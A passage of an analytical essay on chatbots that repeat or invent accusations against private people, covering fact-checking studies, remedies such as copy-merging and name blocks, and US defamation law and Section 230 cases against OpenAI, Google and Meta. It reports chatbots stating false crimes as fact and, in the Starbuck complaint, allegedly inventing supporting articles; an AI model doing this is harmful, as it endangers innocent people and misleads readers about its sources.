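Filtering changed almost nothing, and weighting made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible page may not address the claim. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a police notice about a road closure might have a relevance of 0.3 and a credibility of 1. Nora Tellwright's denial might have a relevance of 0.9 but a credibility of 0.1 because it comes from a new account. The notice scores 1.10 and the denial 0.98, so the notice ranks higher even though it contains nothing about who was driving.

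Providing background raised scores by one or two points. Even that gain should be interpreted cautiously, because 486 of the 611 claims were false, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%, better than all but one entry in the table. On a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, background still raised Mistral's score from 70.8 to 73.1, so the improvement didn't come only from answering "no" more often.

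Descriptions of outlets take work to write and give the model more text to read. For outlets without an expert rating, the researchers had a model write the description after 42 Google queries about each one. Their automatic credibility ratings matched expert labels only 70% of the time, and including those ratings in the filtering reduced Llama's accuracy to 67.1%.

A shared library of background material would cut search costs. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) built one from 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets, had eight models write a profile of each outlet with and without it, and measured what share of the facts in a volunteer-written profile also appeared in the model's. GPT-4o-mini had the best result, which rose from 28.3% to 29.8% with the library. GPT-5-mini gained more, from 24.8% to 27.8%, but its error rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and its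 profiles doubled in length. These gains are modest, and they are for established outlets that people have written a lot about.

### Evidence that somebody has already checked

Curated evidence produced much larger improvements. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the few summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Models built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard ones. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, while Google's models scored lower with search than without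 it.

However, the database contained the answers, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six closest matches 98% of the time. The test shows that a model can find and use a professional's conclusion when the database includes one. That is useful, but much easier than judging a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news and think models might do worse on it.

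In Christi Hill's case, a database that included Full Fact's article would have given Grok the right answer once the article appeared. On the evening of the crash, the database would have had nothing about Tellwright, and the closest matches would have been fact-checks about other people. The models could answer "Not Enough Information", which was the correct response in her case, but the test rarely required that answer.

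### Why outlet ratings miss personal accounts

A rating summarises a source's track record. Outsiders can check a newspaper's owners, editors and years of articles, but the account that first named Tellwright had a few dozen followers and perhaps no record of making claims about crime. Rating the platform instead would be useless, because police forces and trolls both post on x.com.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) searched Media Bias/Fact Check for every link cited in a set of Community Notes. They found ratings for 57.9% of the links in notes written by their own AI system and 38.4% of those in notes written by people. Social platforms were the largest group without ratings. CONFACT doesn't cover this problem, because Ge and colleagues excluded claims from social media platforms, which they considered harder for search engines to find.

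A developer must then decide how to treat an account with no rating. If the system counts it as unreliable, it discards the accusation, but also Tellwright's denial and the LinkedIn post in which Hill defended herself. If the system counts it as neutral, it does not filter out the accusation. An account's age and past posts could help a little, though someone who has posted honestly for ten years can still make a mistaken accusation.

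Asking how the author knows would be more useful. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes an instruction for grading AI research agents that does this by tracing each source to its "evidence root", where its support for the claim began. Two articles based on one press release share a root, while two reporters who each interviewed a witness have separate roots. The post from 6.20 relies only on the colour of a car, so neither it nor its forty copies have a root connecting Tellwright to the crash.

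### Merging copied posts

Merging has the best test results of the remedies that act while the model prepares its answer. In merging, software groups reports that appear to copy each other and shows the model one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and asking two small models which claims to accept. One detector, which looked for shared five-word sequences, missed all 10,260 reworded copies, so the researchers added another that compares names, dates, figures and quotations. The software treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items in it are new.

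| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies merged | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two sources that had agreed on a story | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

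The first row overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had used the five-word detector to find those copies. The rows on rewording don't have this problem, and they show large reductions. Phi4's acceptance of true claims fell only slightly, but Llama 3.2's fell by ten points, since repetition had also led it to accept true claims. Merging can't help much when a model accepts a claim from a single report. In a simulated version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 65% of the copied falsehoods after merging, down from 75%.

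Posts on X would be harder to sort than articles because they contain so few details. Suppose the first post says "The driver was Nora Tellwright" and later ones say:

- "Nora Tellwright hit him and drove off." The only name is already in the first post, so the software correctly treats this as a copy.
- "I was at the crossing and saw Nora Tellwright hit him." This also contains nothing new by the software's count, so a genuine witness would disappear into the group.
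- "Nora Tellwright from Millgate Dental did it at 6 p.m." Two of the three items are new, so the software counts an embellished copy as a separate report.

The test on articles suggests the same weakness. When journalists had rewritten a wire story or press release in the usual way, adding their own details, the second detector recognised only 17% of the rewritten articles as copies.

### Requiring an independent source before naming anyone

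A stricter rule would let a chatbot name someone as a culprit only when at least two independent sources do. None of the studies described here tested that rule on accusations, but Metales and colleagues tested a general form of it, which accepts any claim that reaches the system through two separate groups of reports. With both detectors running, the rule let through 1% of the word-for-word falsehoods, 10% of the reworded ones and 45% of those with invented details. It also accepted 99% of the falsehoods from two sources that had agreed on a story, so two friends with a grudge could get a false accusation past it.

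The rule rejected half of the true claims because the researchers had arranged for half of them to come from a single source, so this figure reflects their set-up rather than real news. In a simulation where 80% of true claims had one source, the rule accepted only 22% of true claims. In practice, the share of true accusations it rejected would depend on how many begin with one person, which for some crimes is probably most of them.

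The rule could have an exception for official announcements, which would have let chatbots name the man the FBI identified in Boston. The exception would need a further safeguard, because a post can claim official confirmation, as one did when it said the police had confirmed Tellwright's name. A chatbot that finds such a post should look for the police statement. If there is none, it should treat the claimed confirmation as part of the rumour.

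### Declining to name private people

The strictest version bars the chatbot from naming a private individual as a suspect unless the authorities have done so. There is some evidence that models can learn similar restraint. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, describes a pre-release test of whether the model could be made to invent a lawsuit against a real private person or get part of that person's biography wrong. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, and otherwise added disclaimers or described someone readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. Results varied a lot by language and name. The test covered only fabrication, so a model that does well on it may still repeat an accusation it finds in many posts.

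How a chatbot should avoid repeating an accusation depends on the question. Suppose social media users accuse Nora Tellwright of being the driver who hit a cyclist, but nobody has produced any evidence. If someone asks the chatbot who hit the cyclist, "The police have not named the driver" answers the question and protects Tellwright. If he asks whether it was Tellwright, refusing to discuss her could easily look like confirmation, and it would leave out the lack of evidence, the one fact that might help her. A sensible rule would stop the chatbot from introducing a name but let it say that an accusation already in the question is unsupported.

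The chatbot would also have to decide who counts as private. A police officer on duty has a public role, but the person named as that officer may be someone else, as Hill was. Users can also get round the rule by asking for "the receptionist everyone is talking about", or for her workplace instead of her name. No test described here measures how often this would work.

### Correcting and deleting a false answer

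Once a false answer is public, the company can correct or delete it. Chatbots can use corrections in later answers, as Grok did when it cited the Community Note on the generated airport video. Corrections can also slow sharing between people. One study found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared on it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But somebody has to write the correction, and the people who read the original answer may never see it.

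Deleting the answer should keep later searches from returning it as a second source for the accusation. Deletion can't remove screenshots or the original posts, so the next person to ask may get the same answer. A developer could also bar the chatbot from using its own past replies as evidence, including any in a thread it fetches. These are proposals, and none of the tests above measures how much deletion reduces repetition.

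### Blocking a name

When ordinary fixes fail, a company can stop its chatbot from discussing a person at all. Meta did this with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued the company in April 2025. Meta AI had falsely said that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he was in Tennessee. Starbuck is a public figure and Meta AI seems to have made up the false statements, so his case is evidence about blocking but not about chatbots that read live feeds.

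Starbuck alleges in the complaint *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) that Meta left the statements up for months after he reported them, then removed his name from written answers. Meta AI then answered direct questions about him with an apology and a refusal to help, according to an AI Incident Database article that cites the complaint and tests by The Wall Street Journal.

The block stopped direct written questions from producing the accusation, but it didn't cover all of Meta AI's other output. According to the complaint, Meta AI's voice feature was falsely telling people that same April that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot and had promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck also said that Meta AI still included his name in news stories, and that users could then ask for more about him (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's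 chief global affairs officer, apologised and said that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

Blocking also prevented correct answers. According to the complaint, when Starbuck's team asked ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both said that he had not been at the riot and that the false statement came from Meta AI. A reader who had seen the accusation would learn from that answer that it was false, but would not learn this from an apology for being unable to help.

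The reports on Starbuck don't mention anyone else with his name, but a filter that looks only for a name will affect everyone who has it. Suppose a company blocks "Nora Tellwright" to protect the receptionist. The other Nora Tellwright runs a bakery in the next county and isn't involved in any accusation. Customers who ask the chatbot for her opening hours will get a refusal, and some will wonder whether she has done something wrong. If she later wins an award or stands for the council, the chatbot can't say so. The filter would still let through "N. Tellwright", a misspelling, or a photograph without a name.

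A company could instead block the name only when it appears with other details, such as the crash or the practice. That would spare the baker most of the trouble, but the chatbot would have to tell the two women apart, and its failure to do so is what causes misidentification. A block also needs an end date, or the receptionist will still be missing from answers long after people stop repeating the rumour.

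### Notes that people approve before publication

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers submit AI-written Community Notes on disputed posts. The notes appear publicly only if human raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer in this system from November 2025 to January 2026. For posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading, Grok 4 Fast searched X and the web, and GPT-5-mini then either wrote a note or skipped the post. It skipped 29.0% of the posts as unlikely to mislead readers and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Notes that passed automatic checks on links, length and tone went to the raters. The researchers compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts.

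Raters gave the AI notes better marks. The advantage was about ten percentage points among politically moderate raters and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right. But X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, against 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing, because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes came out slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters called the AI notes unnecessary more often, partly because the AI took jokes literally.

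These ratings measure helpfulness. Li and Bakker didn't separately check whether the notes were true, and they didn't study accusations against private people. Still, the raters held back about 87% of what the model wrote, while a false reply from Grok goes out with no human check.

X has since expanded the approach. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using 22% of the raters' work. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. The main constraint is human attention. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it, so the AI writer skips posts that too few people are likely to see, which would include a post by an account with a few dozen followers.

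One proposal is for chatbots to use the same design to hold back replies that accuse a private individual until people have approved them. Grok wrote more than 100,000 posts a day in June 2025, so checking them all at ten ratings each would take over a million ratings a day. Checking only accusations would take far fewer, but raters would have to read each one, and the person asking would have to wait.

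Agreement between political opponents is also unlikely to protect Tellwright. Such agreement helps with partisan claims because the two sides start from different assumptions. But a rumour about a dental receptionist is not partisan, and a left-wing and a right-wing rater who had read the same forty posts could easily both approve it.

### The cost to people whose accusations are true

Strict sourcing rules can silence people who are telling the truth. A woman whose employer assaulted her may be the only witness, with no lawyer, no interested reporter and no police report that anyone has acted on. If a chatbot repeats only what institutions confirm, it will give her employer's press release more weight than her account. The institution itself may also be at fault. In Henry Nowak's case, the police force released the footage nearly six months after his arrest. A rule requiring official confirmation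 would have left anyone who complained about his treatment in the meantime without support.

People can still read and share her post when the chatbot leaves it out of its answers. But being left out matters more as people use chatbots instead of search.

A better reply is to change the rule to a test of where the evidence originated. Her first-hand account would then count as evidence even though no institution supports her, and a newspaper article that only rewrote the employer's statement would not. This test would treat her better than the outlet ratings in CONFACT could. But her account would still not meet a two-source requirement, and a liar can also claim to have been there.

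The rule can also be narrow, barring the chatbot only from naming a private individual as guilty. The chatbot could still report accusations against companies, police forces and politicians, stating clearly who is making them and on what evidence. It could also describe what the woman says happened without naming the man. The people who would lose most are those trying to warn others about a dangerous private person, because their warning is of little use without the name.

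It is usually safer for a chatbot to withhold a name, because it can supply a correct one once there is more evidence, whereas the harm from a wrong one can come quickly. Hill was in a safe house within two days of the footage coming out. This argument is weaker when the accused person is still a danger to others, since a two-day delay could get someone hurt. But a chatbot reading strangers' posts has little means of telling such a case from a false alarm, and it can direct anyone who fears immediate harm to the police without repeating the name.

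The objection therefore seems strong enough to rule out a general filter against low-rated or unknown sources, which did little good in the tests anyway. It is much weaker against a rule that stops a chatbot from saying in its own words that a named private person is guilty.

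## Defamation law in the United States

A company that lets its chatbot name private people as culprits may have to pay for the harm. In the United States, the obvious claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. Defamation is mostly state law, limited by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The best-known chatbot cases so far concern accusations that the software made up rather than repeated from live posts, so Nora Tellwright's lawyer would have to argue largely from older rules.

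### What a claimant has to prove

The elements vary a little between states. For Delaware, Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five:

- the statement is defamatory, meaning that it would lower a person in other people's eyes;
- the defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person;
- it refers to the claimant;
- the recipient would understand it as defamatory;
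- it caused injury.

The claimant must also show fault, and on matters of public concern usually has to prove that the statement was false.

The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures too, have had to prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, for instance by publishing it despite serious doubts. It doesn't require spite, despite the name. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

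Private individuals can prove defamation more easily than public figures because of *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The Supreme Court let each state choose its own standard for private claimants, provided that it required some fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Court reasoned that public figures have usually sought attention and can answer a falsehood through the press, whereas private people have less opportunity to reply. Tellwright is also a private person with less opportunity to reply than a public figure would have.

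*Gertz* also limited damages. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation, distress and harm to reputation. If the statement concerns a matter of public interest, as an accusation of a hit-and-run probably does, the plaintiff must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages that a court presumes without proof of injury.

Forty posts about Tellwright would not make her a public figure. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that defendants can't create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure. Christi Hill's case would be harder to classify under American law, because courts commonly treat police officers as public officials, and Hill had left the force.

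### Repeating somebody else's accusation

Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement can be as liable as the person who first made it. Attributing the statement to others is no defence, and adding "allegedly" seldom helps. The answer "Many people on X say the driver was Nora Tellwright" could therefore be an accurate report of the posts and still be defamatory, because the court asks whether Tellwright hit the cyclist, not whether somebody on X said so.

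*Defamation in the AI Age*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, gives the example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player. The chatbot falsely attributes a namesake's arrest to him, the newspaper prints the claim, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform. A user who posts a screenshot of Grok's answer about Tellwright is in much the same position as the newspaper.

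The person who asks the question may also be liable. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, said in First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment* that typing a false accusation into a chatbot is generally not defamation, because only a computer receives it. On X, however, the question is a public post, so anyone who writes "@grok why did Nora Tellwright drive away?" is also telling other readers that she drove away.

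Bookshops and newsstands have more protection than publishers because they are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that what they sold was defamatory. Notice can therefore create liability. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written a sexual slur about a woman, with her telephone number, on the men's room wall of a tavern. Her husband called to demand its removal, and the bartender said he was busy. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owners liable for republication if they knowingly left the words up after a reasonable chance to remove them.

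Journalists sometimes need to report an accusation without vouching for it, and some courts protect this under a privilege usually called neutral reportage. The leading case is *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), about a New York Times report that a conservation group had accused scientists of taking money to lie about pesticides. A federal appeals court held that the newspaper was protected even if its reporter doubted the charge, because the accuser was a responsible and prominent organisation, the scientists were public figures, and the report was accurate and disinterested.

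Other courts, including Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in 2004, have rejected the privilege, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. Even where it exists, it would poorly fit Grok's answer about Tellwright, because an anonymous account isn't a prominent organisation, Tellwright isn't a public figure, and "The driver was Nora Tellwright" states the accusation as fact instead of reporting that someone made it. A separate and much better established privilege covers fair reports of official proceedings and records. It would help a chatbot that accurately summarised a police announcement, but the police had announced nothing about Tellwright.

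### Section 230 and other people's posts

The republication rule could make X liable for an enormous number of posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely prevents this. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by another "information content provider", which means anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. X is therefore generally not liable for what its users post, though the users are.

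Section 230 protects an online service even after someone tells it that a post is defamatory. In 1995 somebody posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though the company knew about the posts. The court feared that if services could be liable once notified, they would delete anything that drew a complaint, whether or not it was true. An online service is therefore protected in a situation where a tavern owner who ignored a telephone complaint could be liable.

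Section 230 also protects users who pass on what others wrote. California's Supreme Court applied it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) to a woman who had reposted another person's article. It would probably protect most of the forty accounts that spread Tellwright's name if they only used the repost button, but not anyone who wrote the accusation in their own words. The account that added a false police confirmation would be responsible for that addition.

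### Quoting, summarising and asserting

Section 230 was written for services that only searched users' posts, but Grok searches posts and then writes its own text. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, frames the question as whether an AI output is information from "another" provider or the company's own speech.

Volokh argues for the second view in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Courts deny protection to a company that "materially contributes" to what makes the content unlawful. He says a program does this when it assembles an accusation from text that contains no such accusation, even though every word came from somewhere else. A person who built a libel by copying single words from many web pages would be responsible for it.

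He also argues from policy that readers recognise a blog post as the blogger's speech but give a chatbot's answer whatever credibility the chatbot has, which can make the answer more damaging. He adds that if Section 230 protected statements a program made up, the victim would have no one to sue, because there is no human author.

The second argument is much weaker when the chatbot repeats a post, because Tellwright could in principle sue the person who first named her. That person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, and American courts usually want some evidence that a claim is sound before they order a platform to identify an anonymous user. But Congress accepted those problems when it protected platforms. The argument about credibility applies fully to Tellwright's case, because the stranger did not want to rely on the posts alone and so asked Grok.

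Volokh himself allows in a footnote that a program which accurately restates or summarises material from its training data "may still be immune", even if it changes the words. He was not writing about live search, but his reasoning seems to apply to it. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that immunity should fail when the false claim "never existed in any form" before the chatbot published it. That argument would not help Tellwright, because forty posts accusing her existed before Grok answered.

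The case for protecting chatbots builds on the older decisions about editing and search. Jess Miers, in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), points to precedent that a service doesn't become the creator of other people's content by using algorithms to arrange it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search excerpt had run the end of one court case into the start of another, which put the name of a man with no connection to any such crime beside the words "indecency with a child". A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only reproduced text from another site.

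A second appeals court distinguished between two kinds of editing in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website that corrects spelling or trims a user's message remains protected, but one that removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did *not* steal a painting has created the libel itself. A chatbot can similarly remove doubt from a post. If the first post said "Same colour car as Nora Tellwright's, could it be her?" and Grok wrote "The driver was Nora Tellwright", Grok turned a question into an accusation. If the post already said that she was the driver, Grok's contribution is harder to identify.

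The table below applies these rules to four possible replies. The last column is a prediction, because no court in the cases described here has ruled on this exact question.

| Form of reply | Example | Likely position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | One user wrote, "The driver was Nora Tellwright" | Probably protected, like an excerpt in search results |
| Attributed summary | Several users say that Nora Tellwright was the driver | Open, with a fair argument for protection if the summary is accurate |
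| Assertion | The driver was Nora Tellwright | Open, with a weaker argument for protection, especially if the posts were only guesses |
| Assertion with an invention | The driver was Nora Tellwright, who has a previous conviction | Probably unprotected, at least for the conviction |

A company therefore has a legal reason to make its chatbot quote posts. Readers would at least learn who wrote them, but accurately quoting forty false posts could still lead people to threaten Tellwright, and she would have little remedy against the company.

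Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) suggests that search tools which retrieve and combine web pages in real time are becoming less like neutral platforms and more like content creators. The closest rulings come from two fraud cases that a federal judge in California decided on the same day in March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains both. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's software had expanded scammers' prompts into finished advertisements with AI-generated text and images. The judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the language but Meta had created it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the judge held that Section 230 barred a claim that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers wrote themselves.

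Tellwright would compare Grok's sentence with the advertisements in *Bouck*, and xAI would compare its search of users' posts with the amplification in *Suddeth*. Tellwright's comparison seems to fit an assertion in new words better. But Meta's tool allegedly generated some of the false statements itself, while Grok may have added nothing false to what it read. *Bouck* is also weak authority, because the judge was provisionally accepting the investors' allegations and dismissed the case that June on securities law grounds. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a trend towards courts refusing Section 230 immunity, at least when a defendant asks for dismissal.

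In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that the First Amendment should protect AI output as much as it protects The New York Times. Security Management reports that a Munich court has taken the opposite view of free speech protection. Even with the same protection as newspapers, AI companies could still lose defamation cases, as newspapers can.

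Volokh also presents an argument against his own position in *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. A chatbot's answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks, and liability might deprive people of it. The argument has some force for a lawyer or reporter who has the original documents, but much less for a reader who comes across Grok's reply in a thread about a crash and never meant to do research.

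### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, who hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision on the evidence without a trial, for three separate reasons.

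The first concerned how a reader would understand the output. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken it as "actual facts". Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists the circumstances: ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the linked document, the lawsuit was newer than its training data, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate answers. The journalist had also seen ChatGPT invent things before, had access to the real complaint, and worked out within about ninety minutes that the answer was untrue.

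Walters also failed to prove fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning that he had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Releasing a product that sometimes makes mistakes was not negligent in itself, because otherwise OpenAI would be liable however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, not just negligence, and he did not challenge an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

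Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not first asked for a retraction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, and points out that if disclaimers were always enough, such lawsuits would be pointless. The ruling depended on one sceptical reader who had the right document, but readers of a public reply about Tellwright would have no document to compare it with.

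### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, whose name Meta had blocked from its chatbot's written answers, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 chatbot answers from August to October that falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the accusations was true.

On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, without finding that Google had defamed anyone. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour, and considers only whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

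Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the answers. He had described two people who approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and he also relied on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly call its chatbot a habitual liar and then believe that number. The judge replied that the number might be right and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could test it. That is a reasonable ruling on a motion to dismiss, but the number is poor evidence because nothing yet shows that the chatbot had access to any record of its answers.

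The judge distinguished *Walters* on disclaimers because the Georgia court had decided that case after discovery. In the Google case, there was not yet evidence of what warnings Google displayed, how prominent they were or who saw them. Delaware law also requires only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the recipient believed it.

Both sides agreed, for the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. His strongest allegation is that he had notified Google. He had complained about an earlier Google chatbot in public posts in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 answers came after the second letter. The court doesn't know exactly what the letters said. If they identified the same false statements, and the responsible people at Google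 knew and could have acted but didn't, that would be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this about particular people, because a company's general awareness isn't enough.

The judge also counted Starbuck's claim that the chatbot invented its sources. On damages, Google said that Tennessee law applies and does not presume harm. The judge found that Starbuck's account of his emotional distress was enough at this stage.

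The opinion does not discuss Section 230. A week later, *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), by two law professors, discussed the case and argued that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That view is easiest to defend on Starbuck's facts, because he says Google's AI invented both the accusations and the articles that supposedly supported them.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

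The claimant in the third case is Wolf River, a solar panel installer in Minnesota. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allegedly included a statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says this was false and that none of the pages Google cited contained that statement.

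Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific losses. A customer with a $150,000 contract raised the supposed lawsuit on 5 March 2025 and cancelled, although the chief executive had explained that the claim was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

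The January 2026 ruling sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts without deciding whether anyone had been negligent or whether Section 230 applied. Google had tried to move the case to federal court, which a defendant must do within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. The judge held that the 30 days began with Wolf River's letter of 14 March 2025, which stated the $24.7 million figure. Google did not file until 9 June, 87 days later.

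In another case, in Illinois, an AI Overview allegedly stated falsely that a man was serving a life sentence for several murders. Google argued in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as conveying facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

### Nora Tellwright as a claimant

Suppose the crash happened in a US state and trolls ran the accounts that named Tellwright, including the one that invented a police confirmation. She asks xAI for a correction at nine the next morning and later sues.

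Publication would be easy to prove because the stranger who asked the question read the reply, and one reader other than Tellwright is enough. X's view count for the post would show how far it spread. A private answer would be much harder to prove without xAI's records.

She could also prove the accusation was false, using her employer's record that she was at work and the arrest of somebody else. Falsely accusing someone of injuring a cyclist and fleeing is plainly defamatory, and Grok identified her by name.

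Fault would be the main dispute if the case got past Section 230. As a private individual, she would need to prove only negligence in most states, but she would have to show what reasonable care required, which Walters failed to do. An expert could testify that software can group copied posts, that a search for a police statement would have found none, and that "The police have not named the driver" would have answered the question. Courts have often let newspapers rely on a reputable news agency without checking its story, but anonymous accounts have no comparable reputation.

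xAI could answer that researchers had hardly tested such remedies on accusations, and that no system catches every error. It could also point to whatever its competitors do. Goldman warns that a large company can in effect set the industry standard by which a court then judges it. Evidence that xAI already knew of similar mistakes, such as the one about Hill, would help Tellwright more than a general claim that chatbots make things up.

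A disclaimer in xAI's terms of service should carry less weight than it did in *Walters*. Tellwright never agreed to those terms, and people who saw the reply in a thread or a screenshot may never have read them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that a general warning about errors doesn't rule out liability. The threatening calls to the dental practice would also be evidence that some readers took the accusation seriously. A specific caveat in the reply, such as "I can't confirm this", would help xAI more, unless the next sentence named Tellwright as the driver anyway.

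For Grok's first reply, she would have to rely on negligence, because nobody at xAI is likely to have known about her before her message at nine o'clock. If Grok repeated the accusation that afternoon, she could argue that xAI by then knew of a specific falsehood and had the means to stop it. That could support actual malice and make punitive damages possible, but she would still need to show that the message reached somebody responsible for Grok. xAI could reply that Grok's answers vary and that it can't prevent every rewording, but it would have difficulty justifying leaving the original reply online.

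If a court held that the accusation was information from other users, however, *Zeran* would protect xAI after the notice as well as before it.

Damages are harder to prove when a chatbot repeats an accusation than when it invents one, because other people's posts may have caused the harm. If ChatGPT alone invents a crime, any resulting harm comes from ChatGPT, but Tellwright's name was in forty posts before Grok answered. Suppose 30 people telephone the practice with threats and five of them mention Grok. Those five calls would be her best evidence, and xAI would argue that the other 25 callers had read only the posts. A patient who had dismissed the rumour until Grok "confirmed" it would be a particularly useful witness, like Wolf River's customer. Tellwright's own distress would count as actual injury under *Gertz*, though xAI would again attribute most of it to the trolls.

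### When a ruling might come

No American court appears to have ruled on an accusation in one of Grok's written replies. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a class action that began in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok generated. Those images clearly did not come from another user's post, so there is no need to apply Section 230's distinction between repeating and inventing to tell where they came from.

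*Walters* and *Starbuck* are trial-court decisions that don't bind courts in other states, and both involve public figures and invented claims. The court in *Wolf River* may rule on negligence towards a claimant who is not a public figure, but that claimant is a business, and it alleges that Google's sources did not contain the accusation. None of the three cases requires a judge to decide whose speech it is when a chatbot restates what users have just posted.

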